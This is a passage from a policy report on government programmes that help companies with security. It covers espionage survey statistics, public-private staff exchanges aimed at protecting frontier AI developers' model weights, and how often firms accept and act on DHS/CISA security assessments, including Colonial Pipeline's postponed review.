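The damage estimate is much less precise than it looks. Companies estimate their own losses, and Bitkom projects these onto the whole economy. The lower figure for 2026, €211 billion, counts only companies that were sure of an attack. According to Bitkom's press release for the survey, *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026), the upper figure adds some of those that only suspected one. In earlier years about 10 percent of companies only suspected an attack, so Bitkom added the 19 percentage points above that level. This raises the share of companies counted from 67 to 86 percent. Multiplying €211 billion by 86/67 gives €270.8 billion, so the upper figure appears to assume that companies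 that only suspected an attack lost as much, on average, as those that were sure.

Individual items also change implausibly fast. Estimated losses from patent infringement fell from €16 billion to €0.9 billion in one year. Better locks or passwords would reduce some large items, such as €34.9 billion for legal disputes, only indirectly.

The figures for foreign intelligence services need similar caution. Of the 671 affected companies, 667 said they had learned something about who attacked them or from where. Their most common source was their own computer logs, which may show where an attack came from but seldom who ordered it. Only 21 percent relied on an outside investigation. The rise since 2024 could reflect more spying, but more companies were also getting information from the authorities. If BfV tells more victims that a foreign service attacked them, more will say so in a survey, even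 if the number of attacks stays the same.

Bitkom's survey also covers much more than espionage, including thefts of work laptops. In *Nine percent of businesses in Germany fell victim to espionage*, Glitz, Kohaut and Möller asked a narrower question of a broader sample of about 15,000 businesses. In 2023, 9 percent of businesses reported a confirmed case of industrial or economic espionage in the previous five years, as did about 20 percent of those with at least 200 employees. The difference from Bitkom's results comes partly from the wider range of incidents Bitkom counts and partly from its exclusion of the smallest firms. Glitz and colleagues add that a selection effect may have distorted Bitkom's results. They also think the true extent of espionage is probably much greater than their own figure, because many victims never notice.

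Neither survey evaluates the partnership. Bitkom's 2026 report does not give the share of victims that contacted the authorities. The table shows that 50 percent of companies with findings received information, but this information could have come from local police unaware of the initiative. Bitkom's president, Ralf Wintergerst, said that exchange between companies and the state works better than it did a few years ago. BfV's president, Sinan Selen, said at the survey's launch that the results matched his agency's view of the threat. Both run organisations that take part in this cooperation, so an outside opinion would carry more weight.

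### Plans for measurement and reform

The 2026 strategy grew out of a shorter plan, BMI's *Eckpunkte der Nationalen Wirtschaftsschutzstrategie* (2024). It includes a promise to evaluate the agencies' services and to develop indicators to show whether economic protection is improving. The agencies first have to agree on common definitions and a risk scale. The strategy gives no figures for consultations or for companies that changed anything after receiving advice.

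The panel that Glitz and colleagues used could help fill this gap, because it surveys many of the same businesses every year. New questions could cover whether a business had received a warning, what it changed and whether it later suffered an attack. The answers would need careful interpretation, since a well-advised company may report more attacks simply because it notices more of them.

In March 2026 the interior ministry introduced security standards for companies in all industries, as Table.Media's *BMI publishes cross-industry standards for corporate security* (2026) reports. Under the strategy's plan for these standards, each company would choose a protection level based on how important its assets are, how exposed it is and what it can afford. The government also wants to combine many of its discussion groups into one network, modelled on the Domestic Security Alliance Council in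 the United States.

The ministry is also considering requiring companies to appoint someone responsible for security, an idea that came from large companies. This would give the agencies a contact at every company covered. But the ministry wants to exempt companies below a certain size, so the requirement would do little for the small firms that the initiative has struggled to reach.

### Whether the model suits a field with few companies

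Associations are most useful when an agency has to reach thousands of companies and does not know most of them. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, and an intelligence agency could call all of their security chiefs in a morning. Sending a warning through an association would delay it and let more people see it.

German agencies already deal more directly with the country's biggest companies. BSI holds meetings for the 40 companies in the DAX, the main German share index, and BKA has a forum for global companies. BfV's industry discussion groups are probably a better model for frontier AI developers than a newsletter, because members can meet in private and ask questions.

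In a small group, however, it is harder to hide which member was attacked. Few readers could guess which member of an association of thousands had been hacked, but if only five companies train frontier models, the other four might identify the victim from a single technical detail, and they are its competitors. A developer might therefore tell an agency about an attack only if the agency promised not to share the details with the group, which could keep the other four from learning how the attackers got in.

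The associations could still help with the developers' suppliers, which are far more numerous and often have no security staff. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 28 percent of companies knew or suspected that a supplier had suffered data theft, espionage or sabotage, and 41 percent of those companies were affected themselves. An agency could brief the developers in private and send a general warning to builders, equipment makers and software firms through their associations. It would have to word the warning carefully, because mentioning an unusual cooling system might reveal which data centre the spies were interested in.

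## Placing government security experts inside companies

In a secondment, a government agency lends a company an expert for several months. The expert can see how staff behave from day to day and help them build better defences, whereas after a private briefing the official leaves and staff have to work out what to do themselves.

### What an expert learns by staying

A penetration tester might find the departed engineer's account at the imaginary data centre. An expert who stays for six months can watch several people leave, and may notice that nobody tells the IT staff about a departure when the manager is on holiday. The expert can then help write software that closes accounts automatically, and check a month later that it works.

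Some of the best-described postings were outside security. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021), a study of American staff exchanges, describes a manager at a veterans' hospital who spent half of each week for a year at the university hospital across the street. He helped the university hospital improve how it managed nurses and referred patients. A Navy employee had a harder time at a consulting firm, where staff had to network and find their own projects. She thought six months was too short for that. A security expert would also need time to earn enough trust for colleagues to admit their mistakes, so a posting of a few weeks would probably achieve little.

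### The terms of a posting

ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies, sets out in *Intelligence Community Public-Private Talent Exchange* (2022) how those agencies may lend officers to companies and borrow company staff. The agency first vets the company for foreign influence, legal compliance and security problems, and it must reject any foreign-owned company. The agency, the company and the officer then sign an agreement. Either organisation can end the posting at any time, for any reason.

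The agency keeps paying the officer. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for cyber staff. The Department of Defense's *Cyber and Information Technology Exchange Program (CITEP) Implementation Guide* (2023) allows the host company to pay for work travel and training. The host's supervisor directs the visitor's daily work and reviews their performance, and the home supervisor uses that review in the annual appraisal. Visitors may not sell for the host or help it bid for contracts.

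Officers must acknowledge that criminal law forbids them to disclose a company's trade secrets. They must also still follow the rules on classified information, so they could not explain a classified warning to colleagues who lack a security clearance.

ODNI also bans officers on a posting from collecting intelligence or doing counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. The ban should reassure a company worried about hosting an intelligence officer, but it rules out some of the help the company may want most. The officer could probably help design better checks on new staff, but could not investigate an engineer who seemed to be working for a foreign state.

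ODNI's list of required clauses does not include one on who owns the officer's findings. If the officer discovers that anyone with a shared password can copy an AI company's model weights, the duty to protect trade secrets should stop the officer from telling a rival. It is less clear whether the officer may tell the home agency, and the company should settle this before the posting starts.

### Which way people move

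Most documented schemes bring company staff into government. Britain launched the best known, Industry 100, in February 2017. Company employees work at NCSC for between one day a month and one day a week, and their employers keep paying them "to maintain independence". VOA reported a plan to bring in 100 people by the end of the 2017/18 financial year. UKAuthority's *National Cyber Security Centre says it still has roles to fill* reported that, six months after the launch, NCSC had filled some posts but was still advertising others. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that employees of competing companies work side by side at NCSC, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca.

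CISA has run a similar but smaller scheme, the Cyber Innovation Fellows Initiative, in which company experts work at the agency one to two days a week for up to four months. CISA planned to take up to eight fellows in 2022, according to its *Prospective Cyber Fellow Candidates*.

Schemes that place company staff in government agencies may help the company indirectly, through what its employee learns. But under the rules of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), company staff working at a US intelligence agency may not use non-public information for their employer's benefit. If an engineer on loan from an AI developer learned of a plot against it, any warning would presumably have to reach the developer through the agency's usual threat briefings.

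American law also allows movement in the other direction, through at least four schemes.

| Scheme | Legal basis | Length of posting | Service the government employee owes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies' exchange | 2019 law | 3 months to 2 years, extendable to 3 | At least as long as the posting |
| Pentagon's general exchange | Defence act for fiscal year 2017 | 3 months to 2 years, extendable to 4 | Twice as long |
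| Pentagon's cyber exchange (CITEP) | Defence act for fiscal year 2010 | 3 months to 1 year, extendable to 2 | As long |
| DHS's Exemplar programme | Government Employees Training Act of 1958 | Up to 6 months | Three times as long |

The known numbers are small, and most are limits or planned places rather than counts of people who went. CITEP can have no more than 50 participants at a time, counting both directions. Exemplar opened with 10 places, according to The Cipher Brief's *DHS Launches Private Sector Training Pilot Program*. The 2023 guide gives CITEP's legal authority an end date of December 31, 2026. However, the Department of War's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) lists CITEP under the Pentagon's general exchange, which has no end date, so it may continue. (The Department of War is the Pentagon's new name.)

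GAO's *Information Technology* (2006) found that an earlier exchange program for IT staff, open to agencies across the government, had produced no exchanges in its first four years. Only one agency had tried to negotiate one, and the company withdrew because it could not charge its employee's salary to its government contracts.

All four schemes in the table exist mainly to train government employees. ODNI, for example, says officers go to companies to gain skills that the agencies lack. A posting meant to improve a company's defences could still qualify, because the officer would learn from it too.

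### Postings to AI developers

An intelligence agency could probably post an officer to a frontier AI developer under an existing law, the U.S. Code's *Intelligence community public-private talent exchange*. Since a change in December 2024, the law has listed artificial intelligence and cybersecurity among the fields the exchange should focus on.

It is unclear whether any agency has placed security experts inside an AI company. Federal News Network's *Intel agencies look to build skills through public-private talent exchange* reports that the first officers in the intelligence exchange went to space companies. For AI, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Public-Private Talent Exchange Pilot* (2022) described industry experts spending six to 12 months inside the agencies, not government experts working inside companies.

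*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a 2026 overview by Horizon, which places specialists in federal offices, mentions no official posted to a developer. Such postings could still exist, since both sides might prefer to keep them quiet. Former intelligence officers hired by a developer would not count, because they no longer work for the government. Government scientists who test a developer's models would not count either, because they do not join the team that protects the weights.

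The closest example in Horizon's overview to placing government experts inside companies is a 2026 presidential memorandum's instruction for NSA's AI Security Center to work with willing companies. This work could include joint red-team exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centres. NSA could do much of this through visits, but some of it, such as rebuilding a data centre's defences, would suit a longer stay.

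### Too few experts to lend

The main obstacle is that the government itself is short of AI security specialists. Horizon describes an "urgent shortage" of them and has started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to get specialists into federal offices quickly. Horizon recruits people for these jobs, so it has a reason to stress the need, but the White House also seems to think more people are needed. It has ordered more cybersecurity hiring and a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom agencies can call on. The White House's small cyber office has also lost some of its AI specialists, adding to the departures from CISA and NSA.

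Before lending an officer, the head of an intelligence agency must certify that the posting will not harm the agency's mission. A manager with only two AI security specialists would find that hard to certify. An expert placed at one company also cannot spend those months advising several.

Agencies have been slow to lend cyber staff even to each other. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examined a programme that let federal cyber employees work at another agency for six to 12 months. Employees submitted 634 applications, and agencies approved eight. Managers' reluctance was not the only reason, as many applicants did not have permission to apply, lacked the right qualifications or were ineligible contractors. Officials also said that managers found it easier to move staff within their own agency. The programme has now effectively stopped.

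The shortage would matter less if the expert did not have to be an AI specialist. A frontier developer already employs people who understand its models, but it may have nobody who knows how a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer. A counterintelligence officer could probably learn enough about model weights in a few weeks. Agencies would then have more people to choose from, although those people are also busy.

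### Loyalty, secrets, rivals and pay

An officer who works beside the same people for months may start to defend their decisions. The US Office of Government Ethics warned of "divided loyalties" among company employees who work in government while their employers pay them. An officer on a government salary has less of a conflict, but might still hope for a job at the company. Such a bias would matter most if the officer later helped decide whether the company's security was good enough, so the agency should keep the officer out of those decisions for a time.

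The risk to trade secrets is easier to reduce, because the officer does not need to see everything. For example, the officer does not need a copy of the weights, or knowledge of how the company trained the model, to check who can download them. The developer still has to trust the agency with detailed knowledge of the developer's weaknesses, as it would after a penetration test.

Rivals may object that the government is giving one developer months of free expert help. The agency could offer every developer the same terms, but an officer who moved from one to the next would carry each company's secrets to its competitors. Sending a different officer to each company would avoid this but use more of the agency's scarce staff. Industry 100 is less open to charges of favouritism because competitors' employees work together on government premises and no company gets its own expert.

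In 2006 an industry council representing about 500 companies also told GAO that a company might learn something during an exchange that disqualified it from bidding for a government contract. CITEP's ban on procurement work should reduce this risk. Another safeguard limited company employees' contact with their former office for one to two years after they returned from the Pentagon's general exchange, but Congress removed those limits in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The change should make it easier to recruit company experts, but a rival might reasonably see those contacts as an unfair advantage.

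The government could also lose the officer to a developer that pays far more. Managers of American exchanges told the Partnership for Public Service that they could not recall losing anyone this way. This is mildly reassuring, but they were speaking in 2021 about small programmes, and probably few of their participants were as attractive to employers as AI security specialists are now. The duty to return to government would do little to keep the officer from leaving. An intelligence officer who breaks it must repay the costs of the posting, excluding salary and benefits. After six months, that might be little more than travel and training, which a frontier developer could easily pay for the officer.

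### An illustration of a six-month posting

The terms below are invented. They show how an agency could lend a red-team specialist to a frontier developer's security team.

| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Task | Find ways a foreign service could copy the weights through staff accounts, and help close them |
| Pay | The agency pays the salary, and the developer pays for work travel |
| Direction | The developer's head of security sets the daily work, and the agency may not ask for information about staff or models |
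| Company information | The specialist sees network plans, access rules and logs, but gets no copy of the weights and no training methods |
| Classified information | It stays at the agency, which briefs two cleared employees of the developer there |
| Findings | The developer owns them, and the agency gets a summary after the developer has removed trade secrets |
| After the posting | The specialist spends at least 12 months back at the agency and takes no part in decisions about the developer or its rivals during that time |
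| Recruitment | The developer agrees not to offer the specialist a job for those 12 months |
| Other developers | The agency offers them the same terms |

In the first month, the specialist might find that 60 employees can copy the weights but only 15 need to. Over the next four months, the developer's engineers could build a system that lets the other 45 use the model without downloading it, while the specialist points out ways to bypass each version. In the last month, the specialist and the developer's own testers would try to break the system.

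If five developers accepted at the same time, the agency would need five such specialists. An agency with one specialist to spare could send that person to each developer in turn, but the fifth developer would wait six years if the specialist returned to the agency for a year after each posting.

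## Which companies take up the offer and which decline

An agency that lends out one expert at a time needs very few companies to accept, but site surveys, network scans and published guidance have to reach thousands. A company may never hear of the service, may hear of it but never get an offer, or may turn the offer down. The companies that accept may also not be the ones the government most wants to protect.

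Suppose 1,000 companies are eligible for an agency's free survey, and the agency considers 100 of them high-priority. Only 400 companies hear about the survey, 200 get an offer, and 120 accept, including 10 high-priority companies. The agency could truthfully report that uptake was 60 percent among companies that got an offer, that it reached 12 percent of all eligible companies, or that it reached 10 percent of the high-priority ones.

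### Which companies have heard of the help

The British government measures awareness of its cyber guidance every year. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos asked 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 whether they had heard of government schemes, including Cyber Aware (tips for individuals and small firms), the 10 Steps (guidance on managing cyber risk), a code of practice for company boards, and the Cyber Essentials certificate.

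| Share of businesses | 1 to 9 employees | 10 to 49 | 50 to 249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of Cyber Aware | 29% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| Had heard of the 10 Steps | 15% | 23% | 34% | 49% |
| Had heard of the code for boards | 14% | 18% | 32% | 51% |
| Had heard of Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Had sought outside advice on cyber threats in the past year | 41% | 58% | 71% | 61% |

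Awareness rises steadily with business size. The figures for the largest businesses are the least certain because only 76 of them answered the question about outside advice, so the apparent drop from 71 to 61 percent may be due to chance.

When Ipsos asked businesses by telephone where they got their advice, 27 percent named a consultant or IT provider, 4 percent named a public body of any kind, and only 1 percent named NCSC. Ipsos did not suggest answers, and names are much harder to recall than to recognise. Some of the advice may also start with NCSC and reach businesses through their IT providers without their knowing. In longer interviews, some owners of small firms said they asked relatives for help, including grandchildren in one case.

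Some companies also seem not to use Cyber Essentials because they haven't heard of it. Thirty-five percent of large businesses hold a certificate, compared with 12 percent of businesses with 10 to 49 employees. If every holder has heard of the scheme, then in both groups roughly half of the businesses that know about it hold a certificate, and the gap comes mostly from how many have heard of it. But companies that already want a certificate are more likely to find out about the scheme, so a publicity campaign might increase uptake less than these figures suggest.

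The share of businesses that recognised at least one government scheme rose from 38 to 58 percent in a year. Part of the rise is probably due to DSIT adding two schemes to the questionnaire, but awareness of the three older schemes also rose, after several years of decline.

American officials have also struggled to make their services known. At the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021), Eric Goldstein, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, agreed that the agency needed to do more to tell companies what it offered. Trade associations seem to have been better informed about the site surveys. Of 12 associations that GAO contacted for its 2012 audit, ten knew about the surveys and assessments, but only six knew whether any of their members had taken part.

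### How many high-priority sites took part

The same audit has unusually detailed figures on which sites accepted, though they cover fiscal years 2009 to 2011, when DHS ran the programme and CISA did not yet exist. In those three years, advisers made 2,946 outreach visits, 1,050 of them to high-priority sites. DHS carried out 2,195 surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments.

To find out how many of these took place at high-priority sites, GAO used a computer program to compare DHS's record of visits with its list of such sites. The two databases had no common numbering, so the program had to compare names and addresses, which could be entered differently in each. One might list "ABC Company" on Main Street and the other "ABC" at the same address, or the same company on "E. Main St." DHS officials then went through more than 10,000 records by hand to match them.

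| | Surveys | Assessments |
|---|---|---|
| GAO: certain matches | 135 | 44 |
| GAO: possible matches | 106 | 23 |
| GAO: share at high-priority sites, counting both | 11% | 10% |
| DHS: matches found by hand | 674 | 173 |
| DHS: share at high-priority sites | 32% | 27% |

The true shares could be higher than GAO's, because its program would have missed any site whose name or address differed too much between the databases. The DHS figures are probably more accurate, since officials who knew the sites could recognise them under different names. But those figures relied on the officials' judgment, and the department had an interest in finding more matches. GAO and DHS also disagreed on the total number of surveys, which DHS put at 2,128.

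Both sets of percentages give the share of surveys that went to high-priority sites, not the share of high-priority owners who said yes. Comparing the number of these surveys with the 1,050 visits to such sites gives a very rough idea of uptake. GAO's count gives about one survey for every four visits, and DHS's gives almost two for every three. Even this comparison assumes that each survey followed one of the recorded visits and that advisers did not visit the same site twice.

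The manager responsible told GAO in July 2011 that half of all surveys and assessments should be at high-priority sites, but nobody had written this goal down. DHS counted 763 surveys in the year to April 2010, of which 299, or 39 percent, were at high-priority sites. It later agreed to set realistic goals, but its plans for 2012 set targets only for the total number of assessments. Officials argued that it was hard to set goals for a service that owners could refuse.

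A low share does not necessarily mean that important sites lacked protection. Some, such as nuclear plants, already had another federal regulator, and DHS often left them to it. DHS was also moving towards studies of whole regions, which used some of the same staff and money.

The records of refusals were even worse. DHS could list only 69 owners who had declined a survey between March 2009 and late 2011. With about 2,200 surveys completed, that would mean 97 percent of owners accepted, which is hard to believe when most advisers had heard several different reasons for declining. Officials admitted that advisers did not report refusals consistently. DHS had told advisers in February 2011 to record why each owner declined, but the form they used had no place for the reasons.

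The officials' reluctance to press owners also makes it unclear what counts as a refusal. An owner who changes the subject after a gentle suggestion has not accepted the survey, but an adviser may not consider that a refusal.

### Why owners decline

Because there was no record of why companies declined, GAO asked the advisers in its 2011 poll. It sent the poll to all 83 advisers who had been in the job for at least a year, and 80 replied. The poll listed possible reasons and asked how often the adviser had heard each one. The table gives the share who answered "often" or "sometimes".

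| Reason for declining | Survey | Vulnerability assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A federal or state regulator already inspects the site | 53% | 45% |
| Legal worries about how DHS would protect and share the information | 53% | 43% |
| Knowing about a weakness could make the owner liable after an incident | 44% | 41% |
| The parent company declines as a matter of policy | 43% | 38% |
| No time or resources | 35% | 41% |
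| A private firm has already assessed the site | 33% | 31% |
| The owner sees little threat | 32% | 22% |
| The site's security is not yet mature enough to benefit | 9% | 9% |

The worry about liability is understandable. If an adviser tells the imaginary data centre that its fence is weak and an intruder later climbs it and injures a guard, the guard's lawyer could argue that the owner knew about the danger and did nothing. An owner who never had a survey could more easily claim ignorance. The legal risk would begin as soon as the report arrived, even though the site would be no safer until the owner acted on the advice.

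More advisers reported hearing "often" about confidentiality than about any other reason for declining the survey. To protect the answers from public release, an owner had to sign a statement under the 2002 law on infrastructure information, and some refused. Goldstein told the House Committee on Homeland Security in 2021 that Congress had already dealt with much of this problem, because the 2002 law and another from 2015 limit how shared information can be used by regulators and in civil lawsuits. He thought companies needed to understand these protections better. But the protections may not stop a lawyer from asking what an owner knew, and they don't address some other fears that Representative Diana Harshbarger said at the hearing she thought companies had, such as losing customers, a falling share price and having to explain themselves to Congress.

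A serious weakness of the survey of advisers is that it did not ask the companies. An adviser who had heard a reason "sometimes" might have heard it from two owners or from 20, so the percentages do not show how common each reason was among companies. Owners may also give a polite reason, such as their lawyers' objections, instead of telling a government official that the visit sounds like a waste of time. Owners who never returned the adviser's call gave no reason. GAO did interview owners and operators at ten high-priority sites, but nine of those sites had taken part in a survey or an assessment.

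About half of the advisers said high-priority sites were as likely as others to accept a survey. Another 22 percent said these sites were more likely to accept, and 24 percent said they were less likely.

When GAO asked advisers what attracted owners, 66 percent called a free chance to improve security a "great incentive", 58 percent said the same of comparison with similar sites, and only 10 percent said so of patriotic duty. The two main attractions would probably matter little to frontier AI developers, which can afford consultants and have few similar competitors.

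### Colonial Pipeline's postponed review

A company can also avoid a review without refusing it. Colonial Pipeline supplied nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel when criminals attacked it with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial discovered the attack on May 7, 2021 and shut down the pipeline, which led to fuel shortages.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the DHS agency that screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Before the attack it relied on voluntary guidelines and reviews. Sonya Proctor, who ran its work on surface transport, described three kinds of review in *Written Testimony of Sonya T. Proctor* (2021). One compared a company's security plan with the guidelines, and another examined individual sites, such as pumping stations. In the third and most technical, the Validated Architecture Design Review,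 TSA and CISA studied how an operator had built its networks, including the systems that control the pipeline, and analysed traffic on the most important parts. According to Stars and Stripes' *Colonial hack exposed governments light touch oversight of pipeline cybersecurity* (2021), TSA had never done a detailed cyber assessment of a pipeline before it introduced this review in December 2018.

Colonial had accepted TSA's help before. Proctor told the House Committee on Homeland Security that TSA had carried out the first two kinds of review at the company. Colonial also said it took part in yearly TSA interviews covering its cyber defences, according to E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber ‘best practices.’ It was still hacked*. But it had not had a design review. TSA proposed one in 2020, and Proctor said discussions continued "over a period of time". Colonial agreed only after the attack, and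 the review was scheduled for the last week of July 2021.

Bonnie Watson Coleman, who chaired the hearing, cited TSA as saying that it had asked Colonial at least 13 times to take part in physical and cyber assessments and that the company had left several emails unanswered. Proctor did not give these details in her own testimony. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, had told the committee a week earlier that the company had not refused the review but had postponed it because of COVID-19 restrictions and a move to a new building. Watson Coleman replied, according to CyberScoop, that "delaying these assessments for so long amounts to declining them". She also said Colonial had turned down a virtual assessment.

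The pandemic was a reasonable excuse in the spring of 2020, but it weakened with time. Stars and Stripes reports that TSA completed 23 design reviews in the first five months of 2021, so other operators had found a way to take part.

Nobody can know whether an earlier review would have stopped the attack. The first known sign of the hackers was a login to Colonial's remote-access system on April 29 with an employee's username and password, according to testimony reported by Cybersecurity Dive. The reviewers might have recommended a stronger login procedure, or might have focused on the systems that run the pipeline. Colonial would also have had to make the changes in time.

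Even after the attack, Colonial turned down CISA's offer to help it deal with the break-in and chose a private firm instead. Goldstein said this was the company's right and described the firm as "well-regarded". When a company makes this choice, CISA learns less about the attack and has less to pass on to other possible victims.

According to GAO, TSA ordered certain pipeline operators in July 2021 to undergo a design review every year, so they could no longer put it off indefinitely.

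### How volunteers distort the results

Because of the selection effect, comparing companies that accept help with those that decline it can give a false picture of what the help achieves. Suppose a sector has 50 careful and 50 careless companies. Each year, 10 percent of the careful ones and 30 percent of the careless ones suffer a break-in. An agency offers them all a useless survey, which most of the careful companies accept and most of the careless ones decline. The companies that accept will tend to have a lower break-in rate than those that decline, even though the survey has no effect.

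| | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 40 | 10 |
| Careless companies | 10 | 40 |
| Break-ins at careful companies | 4 | 1 |
| Break-ins at careless companies | 3 | 12 |
| Share of companies with a break-in | 14% | 26% |

The companies that accepted had just over half as many break-ins as those that declined, even though the survey had no effect. The agency could publish these figures in good faith, believing it had prevented a dozen crimes over a couple of years.

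The distortion can also make a useful service look harmful. Colonial agreed to its design review three weeks after discovering the attack. If many companies ask for help only after an attack, those that accept may have worse security records than the rest.

Company size could similarly distort comparisons in the British survey. Among large businesses, 69 percent reported a cyber breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 42 percent of those with fewer than ten employees. Large businesses are also more than four times as likely to have heard of Cyber Essentials. A comparison that ignored size might therefore show more attacks among businesses that know about the scheme, probably because large businesses attract more attacks and notice more of them.

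## How much of the advice companies carry out

A company that accepts an assessment can still ignore the results. The implementation rate measures how often companies act on them, either as the share of companies that act or as the share of recommendations they carry out. If an adviser gives ten companies ten recommendations each, and every company carries out only the cheapest one, the rate is 100 percent of companies but 10 percent of recommendations. DHS counted sites for the American site surveys, which did not yet make any recommendations.

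### What owners reported in 2011

Between January and September 2011, advisers asked representatives of 610 surveyed sites what they had changed. GAO published the results.

| Answer | Sites | Share of the 610 |
|---|---|---|
| Had completed an improvement | 126 | 21% |
| Had completed one and credited the survey | 102 | 17% |
| Had improvements planned or under way | 250 | 41% |

DHS did not record whether the survey had prompted the plans at the 250 sites. Some sites may be counted in both groups, for example if they had finished new lighting and were planning a fence. At most 376 sites had therefore made or planned any changes, and at least 234, or 38 percent, reported neither.

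The most common completed improvements were in information sharing, which could mean joining a working group, and in physical security. Joining a group takes little more than staff time. Physical security covers everything from lighting to gates, so it is harder to infer from those improvements how much owners were willing to spend.

The 17 percent figure relies on the owners' own accounts. An owner might credit the survey out of politeness, or because it helped win approval for work the site had already planned. Owners could also give the survey too little credit if a manager had forgotten that it first drew attention to a problem.

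### The six-month follow-up

GAO asked representatives of ten sites whether 180 days was long enough to wait before a follow-up. Six said a follow-up at that point would capture only the most basic changes, and the other four did not comment.

Suppose an adviser surveys the imaginary data centre on March 1, and the results arrive at the end of June. The security manager gets prices for a new fence in July. The follow-up comes at the end of August, so DHS records the fence as planned. The board approves next year's budget in November and the builders finish the following May, but DHS never counts the fence as completed unless someone asks again.

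Late results made this worse, because the 180 days started with the survey, before the owner received the dashboard. DHS later fixed much of the delay. It began delivering results online in February 2013, and GAO reports that overdue survey and assessment results fell from 258 in July 2012 to zero by September 2014.

Only 208 of the 610 follow-ups behind the 2011 figures were the scheduled 180-day ones. The other 402 were at sites that had received their survey earlier, because officials wanted data on as many sites as possible. Those owners had more time to act, so the 21 percent figure probably overstates how many would finish something within 180 days.

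DHS also did not record why owners had left a weakness unfixed. A subsidy could help an owner who found the work too expensive, and a threat briefing could help one who doubted the threat, but an owner who thought the adviser was wrong would need a better adviser. In June 2013, DHS added questions about owners' reasons and about planned and unfinished work. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation, but its update does not include any of the owners' answers.

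### The sites that advisers missed

Advisers missed 314 of the 522 follow-ups due at the 180-day mark. Officials said a follow-up depended on the owner being willing and available, but they did not know of anyone who had refused, so many of the missed owners may never have got a call. Even so, an adviser with a long list might call the friendliest owners first, and those owners might also be the most likely to have acted on the advice.

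The table below illustrates how much the missing answers matter. GAO did not report separate results for the 208 sites with a scheduled follow-up, so the table assumes they improved at the pooled rate of 21 percent, which gives 43 sites.

| Assumption about the 314 missed sites | Missed sites that improved | Share of all 522 that improved |
|---|---|---|
| None improved | 0 | 8% |
| They improved half as often as the others | 32 | 14% |
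| They improved equally often | 65 | 21% |
| They improved twice as often | 130 | 33% |
| All of them improved | 314 | 68% |

The top and bottom rows are very unlikely, but even the three middle rows range from one site in seven to one in three. DHS could have narrowed this range cheaply by picking 50 of the missed sites at random and calling until all of them answered, which would have shown the missed sites' rate to within about ten percentage points. The department knew how to do this, since DHS's *Annual Performance Report Fiscal Years 2011* (2012) describes a random sample of owners, with a target margin of error of five points, for a survey about whether the department's products helped them understand their risks.

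### Likely, planned and completed

An agency can report a much higher success rate if it counts intentions. DHS has used both kinds of measure.

In the 2012 report, DHS counted a site only if it had completed at least one improvement that raised its protective measures index within the follow-up period. Staff collected the answers by telephone. The size of the improvement did not matter, so a new fence that added half a point to the index would count as much as rebuilding the site's entire security.

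When DHS analysed its follow-ups again in April 2013, about 26 percent of survey participants and 23 percent of assessment participants had reported completing an improvement, according to GAO. Surprisingly, the assessments did no better, even though they came with specific suggestions and owners had a year to act. Perhaps the suggestions involved bigger projects, or the assessed sites had already made the easy changes, or the difference could be chance. But the figures give little support to the idea that more detailed advice and more time are enough to get companies to act.

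By fiscal year 2016, DHS was publishing a much looser measure, the share of facilities "likely to integrate" what they had learned from a survey or assessment into their security. DHS's *FY 2020-2022 Annual Performance Report* (2021) gives results of 90, 92, 87, 88 and 86 percent for the five years to 2020. All exceeded the target, which rose from 80 to 85 percent.

| Stage | At the data centre | Share of sites |
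|---|---|---|
| Likely to act | The manager expects to use the results | 86% (fiscal year 2020) |
| Planned or under way | The fence is in next year's budget | 41% (2011) |
| Completed | The fence is standing | 21% (2011), 26% of survey participants (2013 analysis) |

These figures come from different years and owners, so they do not show that most owners broke their promises. But a site could count toward the 86 percent without having changed anything.

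CISA does count completed repairs when it examines the federal government's own networks. According to DHS, agencies fixed serious flaws found by CISA's scans on time in 52 percent of cases in fiscal year 2018 and 75 percent in 2020. The results were worse for the government's most sensitive systems. In 2020, agencies fixed within 30 days only 30 percent of the serious flaws that needed quick remedies, such as a software update or a changed setting, against a target of 70 percent. CISA can order federal agencies to fix flaws, so repairs can be slow even when the advice is not voluntary.

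### What factories do with free energy advice

Free energy audits make a useful comparison because an auditor can estimate the cost and benefit of a change in dollars. Under a US Department of Energy programme, university engineering teams visited small and medium-sized factories, recommended specific projects, estimated what each would cost and save, and later asked which ones the factory had adopted. Anderson and Newell (2004) analysed these records in *Information Programs for Technology Adoption* and found that factories adopted about half of the recommended projects.

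Factories adopted half of all recommendations, while 21 percent of surveyed sites completed anything. The gap is much wider than it looks, because the first figure is a share of recommendations and the second is a share of sites. If every factory received four recommendations and had an independent 50 percent chance of adopting each, about 94 percent would adopt at least one. The true share would be lower, because some factories probably adopted everything and others nothing, but it would almost certainly still be well above 21 percent.

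Cost and payback time, the time a project takes to earn back its cost, strongly affected whether factories carried out a recommendation. Anderson and Newell calculated that the factories behaved as if they required a yearly return of 50 to 100 percent, which for a long-lasting project means a payback time of one to two years. A factory with that rule would reject a machine that paid for itself in four years, even if it could borrow the money cheaply.

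Factories also responded about 40 percent more strongly to a project's upfront cost than to its yearly savings. A $2,000 project that saves $2,000 a year is therefore more likely to be carried out than a $200,000 project that saves $200,000 a year, although both pay for themselves in one year. A plant manager can probably approve the smaller project without asking anyone, whereas the larger one may need a loan or a decision from head office.

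The energy records have some of the same flaws as the security ones. The factories had volunteered, they reported their own results, and some would have made the changes without an audit. But the auditors recorded each recommendation with its price and outcome, so researchers could work out what kind of advice factories accepted, which they cannot do from the 2011 security follow-ups.

### Why security advice is harder to act on

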